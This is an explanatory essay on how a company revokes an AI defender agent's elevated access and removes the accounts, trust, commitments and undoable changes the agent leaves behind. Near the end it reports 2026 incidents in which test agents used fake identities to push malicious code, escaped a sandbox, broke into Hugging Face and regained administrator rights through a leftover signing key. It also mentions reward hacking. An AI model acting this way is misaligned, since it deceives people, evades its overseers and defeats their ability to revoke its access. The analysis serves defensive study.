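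### The service accounts and the scan

Suppose the defender agent created a patching account at 1 p.m. and a log-collecting account at 2 p.m., and gave permissions to both. At 3 p.m., the log collector granted a reporting program permission to read logs. At 4 p.m., Dana, an administrator with her own authority over the logs, gave the log collector the same permission because she wanted to use the collector for a nightly report. At 6 p.m., the company revokes the agent's rights using Griffiths and Wade's procedure.

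The patching account loses all its permissions, since they all came from the agent. The log collector can still read logs because of Dana's grant. The reporting program can't, because the log collector gave it that permission an hour before Dana's grant. If the log collector had given it the permission at 5 p.m., the program would have kept its access.

The permission records are now correct, but the agent set the log collector's password and can still log in with it, so Dana's legitimate grant also lets the agent read the logs. The company could change the password, or delete the account and run Dana's report from a new one. Deleting the account comes closer to undoing the elevation, because the account would never have existed without it.

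The recurring scan stops working at 6 p.m. if it runs under the patching account, but if it runs under the log collector, it may keep adding to the agent's map of the network every night. Staff should stop the scan, delete it from the schedule, and remove the agent's access to past results. If they find the scan useful, they can run their own version under an account the agent can't use and store the results where the agent can't read them.

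Whether the company also needs to rebuild 400 servers depends largely on where it kept its record of the emergency. If a complete record of the agent's commands is on a machine the agent couldn't change, and it shows only two new accounts and one scan, the company can reasonably remove those and rotate the secrets without rebuilding. If the record was on one of the 400 servers, the agent could have altered it, so it isn't good evidence that the agent left nothing else behind. If the company also has reason to distrust the agent, it should rebuild, starting with the systems that manage accounts, because anyone with a hidden administrator account there could get into the other servers as soon as they were back in service.

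## Relationships, commitments and dependence

The defender agent spent six hours dealing with the company's administrators and its supplier's security team. Some of these people may now trust it or rely on it, and it may have made promises in the company's name. Administrators can't reset people's memories, agreements or habits by rebuilding all 400 servers and rotating every secret, so the supplier's team may still do what the agent asks.

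### Trust

Trust gives an agent authority when it makes people more willing to use their own permissions at the agent's request. An agent that couldn't send messages couldn't use this trust, but one that reads alerts has to be able to message somebody to report them.

Suppose five administrators can each restart production servers, and the agent may ask any of them. If the company had never elevated the agent, each would have had a 5% chance of agreeing to an unexplained restart. After watching the agent work through the emergency, each has a 30% chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the agent's chance of persuading at least one is

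$$1-0.95^5\approx 0.23\ \text{without the grant,}\qquad 1-0.7^5\approx 0.83\ \text{with it}$$

The retained gain for this outcome is about 0.6 before weighting, even though each administrator would still refuse most requests. If the company warns four of them but forgets the fifth, and the four return to a 5% chance of agreeing, the agent's overall chance is still 0.43, so a third of the gain remains.

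People can earn a lot of access through ordinary good work. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how this happened at xz Utils, free compression software that many Linux systems include. Somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless patch in October 2021 and useful fixes after that. Lasse Collin, who ran the project as an unpaid hobby, wrote in June 2022 that Jia Tan was practically a co-maintainer already. Jia Tan's good work and pressure from other accounts, probably fakes, led Collin to share control, and by the end of that year Jia Tan could change the code directly. Jia Tan published a release in March 2023. In February 2024, 28 months after the first patch, Jia Tan added a backdoor, a hidden way into computers running the software.

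A developer disclosed the backdoor on March 29, 2024. Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), in *xz backdoor*, lists what it then took to end Jia Tan's role:

- He stopped the project's email address from forwarding to Jia Tan.
- He removed a web address whose pages Jia Tan controlled.
- He reviewed past changes to the code and published notes on them.
- He published clean releases on May 29, two months after the disclosure.

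The correction also affected people who had done nothing wrong. GitHub, the site that hosted the code, suspended both Collin's and Jia Tan's accounts, then reinstated Collin's on April 2. On Openwall (2024), a security mailing list, a developer hoped a recent set of Linux kernel patches would get extra scrutiny. Collin had sent those patches himself, and they would have named Jia Tan as a second maintainer of the kernel's xz code.

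In the xz case, Jia Tan used trust to get access. The defender agent would instead become trusted because of the access it had been given. This could happen much faster than it did for Jia Tan, because an agent with administrator rights can do impressive work in an afternoon. The trust may be well founded, but the xz case is a reason not to treat a good record as proof of what an account will do with more power.

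AI agents can build such records too. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes an agent that got several code changes accepted by open-source projects. The agent then emailed maintainers to offer paid consulting, citing those changes as credentials. Its GitHub profile didn't disclose that it was an AI.

### Trust in a false identity

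A company can tell outsiders that its agent no longer has access, but this doesn't help people who know the agent under another name. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, 2026, describes such a case. During a test in late July, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code, which the maintainer refused to do.

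AISI ended all the test runs within an hour of its first alert, but outsiders who had dealt with the agent still believed it was human. Sinan Can Demir, a student who had warned the maintainer about the code, had argued with two of the agent's accounts. He told Reuters, in a report carried by Carrier Management (2026), that their replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He learned that the accounts belonged to an AI only when AISI contacted him.

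AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left there and notify the users it had dealt with. GitHub suspended the fake accounts. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), AISI also contacted the maintainer, Demir, Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI could work out whom to contact because it had transcripts of all 122 runs. A company without such a record might never learn that a relationship existed.

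AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It cautions that it had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some safeguards, so the case is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

### Commitments

Suppose at 3 p.m. the defender agent asks the supplier to keep two engineers on call until midnight at the company's expense, and the supplier agrees. At 6 p.m. the company revokes the agent's rights. At 9 p.m., in a chat channel that the supplier runs, the supplier asks whether to keep the engineers on call for the weekend. The agent, which nobody has removed from the channel, says yes.

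Whether the company has to pay depends on authority in the narrower legal sense, which is one person's power to create legal obligations for another, the principal. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes actual authority, which the principal gives the agent, from ostensible authority, which is based on what the principal has led an outsider to believe. American lawyers usually call the second kind apparent authority.

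If the company's instructions allowed the agent to arrange outside help, it had actual authority at 3 p.m. and the company owes the money. By 9 p.m. it had none. But Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for juries in US federal courts, makes a principal liable anyway if an outsider can prove three things:

1. The principal's words or actions led the outsider to believe that the agent acted for it.
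2. The outsider relied on this to its own detriment.
3. That reliance was reasonable.

The supplier would have a good case if the company's head of security had told it that the agent was handling the incident, because it paid two engineers for a weekend and nobody had told it about the revocation. Its case would be weaker if it had heard about the agent's role only from the agent, because apparent agency cannot arise from the agent's own acts alone.

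Revoking an AI agent's permissions in the company's own systems is like dismissing a human agent in private. Williston explains in *The Law Of Contracts* that notice to the agent ends the agency between agent and principal, but is not enough to free the principal from liability to outsiders. These rules were made for human agents, and courts may not apply them directly to software. A court might instead treat the AI agent's messages as the company's own, which would be unlikely to help the company.

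The 3 p.m. promise costs the company money but, like the database outage, doesn't by itself let the agent do anything more. The agent keeps an advantage because the supplier still believes the agent speaks for the company, which lets the agent spend the company's money three hours after its access was revoked.

### Dependence

In the seventh hour, the agent may be the only one that can explain why it took the database offline and what to check before restarting it. If it needs to look at the server to answer, the quickest solution is to give its rights back. Even if only an administrator can restore those rights, depending on the agent makes the administrator more likely to do so.

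OpenAI had to reverse its withdrawal of GPT-4o for a similar reason, although GPT-4o was a chat model with no elevated access. The dates and statements come from Willison's *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025), OpenAI's retirement announcement (2026), and OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

| Date | What happened | Statement by OpenAI or its chief executive, Sam Altman |
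|---|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Several older models "will be retired" when GPT-5 launches |
| August 8, 2025 | Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers | "ok, we hear you all on 4o" |
| August 12, 2025 | GPT-4o returned for all paying users | Any later withdrawal would come with "plenty of notice" |
| January 29, 2026 | OpenAI announced the final retirement | Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day |
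| February 13, 2026 | GPT-4o left ChatGPT, except for some business uses | Losing it "will feel frustrating for some users" |
| April 3, 2026 | Access for those business uses was due to end | GPT-4o "will be fully retired across all plans" |

In a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025), Altman also wrote that it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on for their work. He thought users were more attached to particular AI models than to earlier technology.

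Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 posts from nine days of the protest. About 13% described reliance on GPT-4o for work, such as routines built around its style, and about 27% described a personal bond with it. The posts came from 381 accounts, so they can't show how common either was among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. Feedback from a small minority was apparently enough to bring GPT-4o back, since OpenAI attributes its return to feedback from "a subset" of its paying users.

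OpenAI didn't reverse the second withdrawal of GPT-4o. This time it gave 15 days' notice, and it had already changed two later models in response to what users missed. Most people had also switched to other models, though the 0.1% figure understates the remaining demand if it counts all users, because only paying users could choose GPT-4o. Users' attachment had still led OpenAI to run the old model for six more months. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, studied 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and concluded that a newer version doesn't necessarily replace what users had.

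An organization can be slow to remove a system even when it feels no attachment to it. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026 and planned to remove the company's products by the end of August. *미 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), which cites the BBC, reports that the Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's model Claude only around the start of October and attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems. That explanation is plausible, but Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) reports that nobody has explained the delay.

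### Whether these gains belong to the agent

None of this changes the agent itself. But to know what the agent could bring about in the seventh hour, the company has to count the administrators' willingness to grant the agent's requests, just as it would count a copied password. The administrators make their own choices, but a password also depends on something outside the agent, because it works only if a server accepts it. The administrators remain responsible for what they agree to.

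People are less predictable than servers. A server accepts a correct password every time, but the maintainer in the AISI case refused despite the pressure. An estimate of retained gain should still include people, with a probability for each outcome, as in the definition.

The objection is stronger for dependence. GPT-4o's users organized their own protest, and there is no sign that the model asked them to. Dependence makes withdrawal harder, but it isn't a retained gain if it has nothing to do with what the agent does after revocation. It becomes one if the agent can use it, for example by telling staff that it can restore the database only with its old rights. This distinction is hard to make when the agent's own behavior created the attachment. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional connection can lead users to oppose its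 withdrawal.

### What the company can do

The company should tell everyone who dealt with the agent, inside and outside the company, that its elevated role has ended, and when. Once the supplier has read this notice, it can no longer reasonably rely on the agent's word, so the agent should lose its apparent authority. The notice doesn't cancel the 3 p.m. promise. It may not reduce people's trust in the agent much either, because an administrator who watched the agent save a server will remember that.

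Changing who may act on the agent's requests is more reliable than trying to change what people think of it. If only one of the five administrators may act on them, the agent's chance of getting a restart falls from 0.83 to 0.30, even if that administrator trusts it as much as before. If the agent had never been given temporary elevated access, its chance with all five available would have been 0.23.

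The company can also have an employee take over contact with the supplier. This is fairly close to what would have happened without the grant, since an employee would probably have written to the supplier. But that employee would have known what both sides said. The one taking over has to read the agent's messages or ask the agent, and asking adds to the company's dependence on it.

Correcting a false belief also has further effects on people. Demir told Reuters that the experience had made him more sympathetic to calls for caution in AI development. If the company tells its supplier that the agent had no right to book the weekend, the supplier may start to doubt messages from the company's human staff, including urgent ones during the next intrusion.

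To reduce dependence, staff can have the agent write down what it did and then restore the database themselves from those notes, without giving it access again. This takes longer than letting the agent do it, and the first attempt may fail. Staff would have known their own reasons if they had decided whether to take the database offline, but because the grant let the agent decide, they have only its account.

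## Changed systems and the limits of undo

By the end of the emergency, the defender agent had patched 350 servers and taken a database offline. Even with full notes on what it did, staff may not be able to restore everything. Some changes are simple to reverse, but others, such as sending a message that someone has already read, can't be undone, and the company can only make up for the damage.

### Actions that a database can undo

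Database designers face this problem because a bank's computer may fail halfway through a transfer, after taking money from one account but before adding it to the other. The database therefore treats both steps as one transaction. The transaction either commits, which makes both steps permanent, or aborts, which leaves no trace of either.

Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, distinguishes three kinds of action. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undoing. Protected actions, such as changing a database record, can be undone by the system, and must be if the transaction aborts. Real actions, such as paying out cash, can't be undone. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, Gray also gave the examples of drilling a hole in metal and firing a missile.

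To be able to undo a protected action, the system writes the old and new values to a log each time it changes a value. If the transaction aborts, the system works back through the log and restores the old values. Gray compares this to the string that Theseus unwound in the Labyrinth and followed back to the entrance, although retracing his path did not undo his killing of the Minotaur.

Undoing a change gets harder once somebody else has used the result. If a second transaction reads a value that the first one wrote, and the first then aborts, the system has to undo the second too, even though the second may already have committed. Databases avoid this by hiding a transaction's changes from others until it commits. This works for a bank transfer that takes a second, but nobody could hide the patches on 350 working servers for six hours.

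### Compensation

Once a transaction has committed, the only way to alter its effects is to run another one. Gray calls this a compensating transaction. For example, a company that has underpaid somebody pays the difference. He also describes a travel agent who books flights, cars and hotel rooms with different firms. Each booking is final when the firm accepts it, so if the customer calls off the trip, the travel agent has to cancel the bookings one by one.

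Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, made this a general method. A long transaction holds up everyone else who needs the same records, so they split it into a sequence of short ones, $T_1$ to $T_n$, each of which commits immediately. They call the whole sequence a saga. Each step $T_i$ has a compensating transaction $C_i$. If the saga fails after step $j$, the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order, so the full history is

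$$T_1,\;T_2,\;\dots,\;T_j,\;C_j,\;\dots,\;C_2,\;C_1$$

A compensation cancels the effect of a step but doesn't necessarily return the database to its original state, as the web article *fault tolerance and data consistency using distributed sagas* points out. Suppose a flight has 40 free seats. A saga books one, which leaves 39, and then another customer books one, which leaves 38. If the saga fails and the system restores the old value of 40, the airline may sell the other customer's seat twice. The compensation should instead add one seat to the current count, which gives 39.

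Adding a seat can cause an error if the system crashes during recovery and starts again. Restoring the value 40 twice does no further harm, but adding a seat twice creates one that doesn't exist. Gray's remedy is to number the changes so that the recovery program can identify which ones it has already reversed.

The method works for seats because additions and subtractions give the same result in any order. Gray wrote that no one knew how far it would generalize. It doesn't help with most of what a defender changes, since software versions and firewall rules aren't quantities. When no automatic compensation works, Gray suggests that the system send a person a request for help.

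### Delaying real actions

The safest way to handle a real action is to delay it. In Gray's design, the database first records the action on a list, then carries it out when the transaction commits and can no longer abort. A cash machine would therefore pay out only after the bank had committed the withdrawal.

Networks of programs need a similar rule if they recover from crashes by returning to a saved state, called a checkpoint. In *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues distinguish methods that rely on checkpoints alone from methods that use a log. With either kind, the system can't undo what it has already sent to a printer, a customer or another company. Under the output-commit rule, a program therefore delays each message to the outside world until no recovery can undo the state that produced it.

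The defender agent could follow this rule only for work that can wait. It could draft its message to the supplier and hold it until an employee had checked the facts. But if it waited to isolate an infected machine, the attacker could use that time to reach other machines. A company grants emergency rights largely so that the agent can take real actions immediately, and output commit can't protect those actions.

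### Five classes of reversibility

A database's designers know what each command does, but an AI agent may use hundreds of tools from different makers. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) proposes five classes for the actions of such agents.

| Class | Name | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, since the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely |
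| R1 | Restorable | Writing back the recorded earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3 | Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or an unlimited amount of work | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Nothing is enough, as with disclosure or destruction without a copy | Never act without authorization |

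An action belongs in R1 only if exact restoration is possible, which has three requirements:

1. A version history, or a copy made before the action, contains the whole earlier state.
2. Whoever took the action can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may contain the whole earlier state without meeting either of the other requirements.

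Restoring an old state requires permission to write it back, so an agent can lose the ability to undo a change when its temporary access ends. While the defender agent is an administrator, it can restore a server's old settings by itself, so a change to them may be R1. When it loses that right at 6 p.m., the same change becomes R3 for the agent, although the server's state is the same. The company should therefore class emergency actions by what its staff could restore.

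An action with several effects takes the class of the one that is hardest to recover from. Unclassified tools count as R4. A company can lower an action's class by saving the earlier state first, but this doesn't work for disclosure, because people who have read the information still know it after a restore.

### Labels and approvals

Waghmare and Sufi used AI assistance to draft a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They labeled 333 tools R0 (no changes), 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4 (irreversible). Of the 203 tools that change anything, 57% are labeled irreversible. Each label reflects the broadest effect a tool can have, so this percentage doesn't measure how often agents take irreversible actions.

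MCP already lets toolmakers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Classifying tools by these marks gave a different result for 118 of the 481 tools that Waghmare and Sufi could compare, partly because toolmakers can't mark an action as compensable.

Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148 of them. Only 75 ratings (50.7%) matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower. Sufi is a co-author and mostly approved batches of ratings that an AI had proposed, so the review wasn't independent and the match rate is weak evidence about accuracy. Of the 34 tools labeled irreversible, 30 kept that label, compared with only one of the 31 labeled exactly restorable. Some of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might see the change and who could reverse it. Both depend on where a company uses the tool, so a label based on the tool alone can't account for them.

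Waghmare and Sufi also replayed records of 2,158 earlier test runs, all with the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see where their rules would have made the agent stop and ask. In 949 of the runs, the agent read material containing planted hostile instructions. The attack achieved its goal in 47 runs, and the researchers could link 29 of those to a particular action.

A simple rule requiring the agent to ask before any action that writes something would have covered 18 of the 29 cases. Waghmare and Sufi's rules would have covered all 29, because once an agent has read data, they classify any tool that could send data out as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. The other 11 cases are covered only if requesting a web page counts as a way to send data out.

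The new rules would not have reduced interruptions. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, they would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, compared with 1,895 under the simple rule. Saving copies first, so that some file edits became R1, would have removed only one of those interruptions. The replay also can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, so it is not evidence that the rules prevent harm.

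### When others have built on a change

The experiments on files, code and databases show more clearly why undoing an agent's changes is hard. In one set, an agent edits a file, a colleague may then edit it too, and a recovery program tries to remove only the agent's edit. The results were the same for all four test files.

| Recovery method | No later edit | Later edit to another paragraph | Later edit to the same line |
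|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the saved copy | Works | Erases the colleague's work | Erases the colleague's work |
| Restore only if the file is unchanged since the agent's edit | Works | Stops and leaves the file alone | Stops and leaves the file alone |
| Merge, using the saved copy to separate the two edits | Works | Removes only the agent's edit | Stops and leaves the file alone |

Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code, has a command that steps back one version. When a contributor had saved a version after the agent's, the command removed the contributor's version from the history and left the agent's in place. Undoing can also be incomplete even when no one has done later work. When the agent's version completed a merge of two lines of work, the documented undo restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was in progress. The draft registry had labeled this action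 R1.

In SQLite, a small database program, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had since added to it. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a test that compared only those two states would have passed. A more careful method restored the old value only if the agent's value was still there. This reversed the agent's change when somebody had edited a different row, and did nothing when somebody had edited the same row.

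The goal of an undo is therefore the state the system would be in now if the agent had never acted, which is also the baseline for retained gain. Suppose the company saved an image of a server just before the agent patched it at 1 p.m., and at 6 p.m. staff find that the patch has broken a reporting program. Restoring the image would fix the program quickly, but if the server stores 40 new orders an hour, restoring it would also delete 200 orders. Uninstalling the patch would keep the orders if the patch can be removed cleanly and hasn't changed the format in which the server stores them.

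Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases deliberately, so the results don't show how often recovery fails in general. They made the changes one at a time and did not test edits made to a file during the undo. They also left out crashes, permission changes and production systems. Their test programs did the merging and checking, because the classifier doesn't make backups or restore anything. All 738 checks of its rules passed, but the expected answers came from the same rules. They conclude that people can state their assumptions about recovery openly and test them. They don't claim that the labels are correct or that using them reduces harm.

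### Rollback in agent systems

Research on agents has paid little attention to undoing their actions. The survey *Always-On Agents*, from June 2026, found some kind of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Some of these systems only restore an agent's own memory or unwind a half-finished task. Fewer still can reverse an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. None of the works reports how often recovery succeeded or what it cost. The share with some form of rollback has grown, though, from zero before 2025 to 9.5% in 2026.

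Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, found a similar gap in 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 40 clearly described how agents use tools and 37 described the records they keep, but only two clearly described recovery. Companies may have recovery methods that they don't publish.

Most existing systems restore the agent and its immediate surroundings. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes DeltaBox, which rolls back files and running programs, and AgentRewind, which saves an agent's context together with its working environment. STRATUS, a system for repairing cloud services, is closer to what a defender needs. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho et al., 2026) reports that STRATUS divides repairs into limited transactions and logs its actions. A separate "undo agent" can reverse them, depending on a measure of the fault's severity.

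Restoring an agent to a checkpoint can cause it to repeat actions it has already taken. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent make a payment at a simulated bank, then restored it to a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent had no record of paying, so it paid again. A bank can normally recognize a repeated request by its reference number, but the agent generated a new number, so the bank treated the request as a new payment. This happened in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one.

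Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back a single-use approval that the agent has already used. In Zheng and colleagues' test, the agent could reuse the approval if the server checked only its signature, but not if the server kept a list of used approvals.

A company may restore its defender agent to an earlier state so that it forgets the emergency. If the agent then goes back to work on the same incident, it may repeat actions it no longer remembers, such as writing to a supplier or resetting passwords that staff have just handed out. Someone has to give it a list of what it has already done, without the secrets it read along the way.

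Zheng and colleagues propose keeping such a list outside the agent. After a restore, a second AI model would compare each new request with the recorded ones. If a request meant the same thing as an earlier one, the system would return the earlier response without carrying out the request again. If it differed, the system would block it until someone explicitly opened a new branch of work. They haven't built this system yet, and they acknowledge that the second model could make mistakes. They found reports of repeated or leftover effects in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) gives a machine-checked specification of how agents should resume, tests five frameworks against it, and provides a fix for the software that saves checkpoints.

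Kang and colleagues' own system, POLAR, looks for a way back before the agent acts. A human expert first records which tools reverse which others, and how completely. POLAR uses these records to assemble a sequence of undo steps, $\pi$, and gives each step $u$ a score $\phi(u)$ from 0 to 1. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

$$\phi(\pi)=\min_{u\in\pi}\phi(u)$$

POLAR blocks an action if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. Suppose the defender agent plans to isolate a server, take a database offline and email the supplier, and the scores for undoing these steps are 0.99, 0.85 and 0. The whole plan scores 0 because of the email.

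Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, using six models. Task scores improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. The gains were largest for weaker models on the airline tasks. In retail, POLAR most often blocked returns, exchanges and order cancellations. Customers can have good reason to ask for these, which may be why the score of one model, GPT-OSS-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

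POLAR's gains may come simply from stopping weak models from acting, rather than from the search for an inverse. When Kang and colleagues ran a version of the airline test in which POLAR blocked almost every change, one model gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 under the full rules. They also never carried out the undo steps to see whether the steps worked.

A defender limited to reversible actions would be of little use in an emergency. Reversibility is more useful for deciding what to save beforehand and which actions need a person's approval.

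### Classing a defender's usual actions

Waghmare and Sufi put changes to access, credentials and availability in R3 as a rule, even when a single command would reverse them. They acknowledge that this groups easily reversed changes with ones that need human help. The table applies their criteria to common defensive actions and adds when each would leave the agent with a retained gain.

| Action | Class | Main reason | When the agent keeps a gain |
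|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating a machine | R3 | It makes a service unavailable | The machine was monitoring the agent |
| Patching a server | R3 | It usually interrupts the service, and others soon build on the result | The agent also changed a setting that gives it access |
| Resetting a password | R3 | It changes a credential | The agent knows the new password |
| Deleting a file | R1 to R4 | It depends on who has a copy and who can restore it | The file would have helped staff detect or stop the agent |
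| Publishing a warning | R4 | It discloses information to outsiders | Readers become more willing to act on the agent's requests |
| Changing an outsider's system | R3 or R4 | Only the owner can restore it | The agent keeps an account there |

Isolation is often the mildest of these actions. Staff can reconnect an office laptop after three hours with little harm done. But if the machine takes customers' payments, reconnecting it won't bring back customers who have gone elsewhere.

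Patching an unused spare server could count as R1 if staff have saved a complete image of it. On a machine in use, even the restart may destroy data. When Waghmare and Sufi restarted the browsers Chromium and Firefox, they lost all text that the web page hadn't saved to persistent storage on the computer. An agent that restarts 300 employees' computers to install a patch could erase a lot of unsaved work that no log records.

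After a password reset, the company shouldn't restore the old password, because the attacker may know it. If a reset locks out the wrong person, the remedy is another reset, and somebody has to confirm that person's identity and give them the new password.

Deletion is the change whose class the agent can improve most. The agent can first move a suspicious file to storage where nothing can run it, so that staff can restore the file if it turns out to be harmless and investigators can study it if not. The deletion is R1 if the agent can restore the file by itself and no outsider has been affected, R3 if restoring it takes a backup administrator, and R4 if there is no copy.

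A company can't take back a false warning by correcting it. If the agent wrongly announces that a supplier's software is infected, customers may switch to a competitor before they see the correction. The output-commit rule therefore suits warnings, since a short delay for a human check may do little harm.

Changes to an outsider's system most clearly fail the test for exact restoration. The company probably has no full record of the earlier state and no right to restore it, and the change has already affected an outsider. Suppose the agent shuts down a supplier's server because attacks seem to come from it. The supplier can restart the server, which makes the shutdown R3 at best, but any data held only in its working memory is gone. If the supplier agrees in advance to the shutdown and its cost, R2 might be a reasonable class.

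### Irreversible changes and retained gain

An irreversible change doesn't necessarily leave the agent more capable. Sales lost while a server was offline can't be recovered, but the loss gives the agent nothing it can use.

Conversely, a change that is easy to reverse can still leave the agent with much more access. An administrator can delete one of the agent's two service accounts in seconds, but the agent can log in with it until somebody does. Anything the agent does through the account in the meantime may be much harder to undo than the account's creation.

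An agent that reads a secret keeps what it learned, but the reading doesn't change the system, so it counts as R0, the class in which Waghmare and Sufi suggest letting agents act freely. If the company relied only on these classes, its defender agent would have to ask before each restart but could read all 60 stored secrets without asking. The extra rule about sending data after reading helps prevent leaks to outsiders, but it probably wouldn't stop the agent from logging in to billing with the password it had read, because the company's own billing system would normally be on the approved list.

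Undoing a change can increase the retained gain. During the emergency, the agent learned which servers had the flaw and how to recognize it. That knowledge is of little use for getting in while the patches are in place, but if the company removed all 350 because some had caused faults, the agent would again know about open flaws on those servers. Restoring old images can also bring back retired passwords, so staff should rotate passwords after any restoration, even if they did so before it.

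## What remained after AI agents lost access in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into real companies' systems during tests of their hacking skills. Nobody had granted these agents access, whereas the company in the running example gives its defender agent administrator rights. In both cases, somebody has to end the access, find what the agents kept and remove it.

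### OpenAI's first clean-up

OpenAI ran its tests in an environment it meant to keep off the internet. Agents in many separate test runs shared an internal store of software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began leaving messages for one another in this store in May and found ways to reach the internet. On June 26, they gained administrator rights over the store.

The agents used the store so heavily that it went down on July 4. The next day, responders found that agents had created an account, repositories and plug-ins, and had changed settings. The responders took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route to administrator rights. They brought a rebuilt store online at 1:16 a.m. UTC on July 6. The rebuild also erased the agents' messages, a side effect according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

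The rebuild probably removed more than the responders had found. OpenAI mentions one unauthorized account in its description of July 5, but its timeline shows agents creating two administrator accounts on June 26.

Agents tried and failed to reach the internet through the new store less than 12 hours after it came online. They succeeded at 12:06 a.m. on July 8, just under 47 hours after the rebuild, and were exchanging messages again that afternoon. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They regained administrator rights over OpenAI's store on July 13, after copying the key it used to sign credentials.

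### Memory or fresh discovery

OpenAI had revoked the agents' credentials and erased their messages, so the agents that returned on July 8 probably weren't using either. They may have found a way out from scratch. But OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the activity during the weeks when agents had the messages and internet access, so something from that period could also have entered its weights.

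The case for fresh discovery is fairly good. OpenAI describes the agents' July 8 methods as new and says the weakness they used was separate from the one it had blocked. The agents also had as much reason as before to look for a way out. Much of the activity came from a test called ExploitGym, in which OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the Hugging Face incident. A persistent agent with an apparently impossible task and one shared service within reach would probably examine that service even if no agent had ever used it to get out.

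Training could still have made the agents more likely to try. OpenAI found that the model increasingly probed the systems around it during one training run, and that training sometimes rewarded this. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program copied the original instead and received a high reward. OpenAI concludes that this reinforcement "may have contributed" to what the model did in July. It also found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly level during training, while serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply.

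The July 8 route was new, so the model can't simply have memorized it from earlier runs. More plausibly, it retained a habit of searching shared services for a way around restrictions. Whether that habit led it to the new route depends on what the same model would have done without it.

Let $g$ be the goal of reaching the internet through the rebuilt store within two days. The baseline is a model with the same training, except that no agent ever had the earlier access. If the real model had a 90% chance of achieving $g$, the retained gain was 0.05 if the baseline model had an 85% chance, or 0.8 if it had a 10% chance. A single return to the internet is consistent with either value. To distinguish between them, OpenAI would have to train a second copy of the model without the affected runs and test both copies many times against an isolated replica of the store. An earlier saved version of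 the model would be a poor substitute for the second copy because it would also be less skilled in general.

OpenAI hasn't published such a test, and the outside review doesn't answer the question either. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that Redwood's chief scientist and two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They focused on July 7 to 13, and the earlier incidents in training were outside their scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only those days.

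If the agents did retain a habit, the first clean-up couldn't have removed it, because the responders dealt with the server and its credentials and left the model alone. Another team at OpenAI had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people leading the July 5 response didn't understand how important this was. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it at first saw the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a security problem. It now attributes the break-in to models resorting to unacceptable strategies on hard tasks.

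### A key left for another model

The second return relied on the leftover signing key mentioned earlier. Agents had copied that key on July 13 and left key material and code for making credentials where anyone using the store could read them. Agents running on a different model found these files on July 19 and made themselves administrators.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identifies the second model as a relative of OpenAI's Astra models. OpenAI says the model had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behavior. The new agents didn't need to remember the earlier runs because the files contained what they needed, so ending every earlier run and wiping its context would have made no difference.

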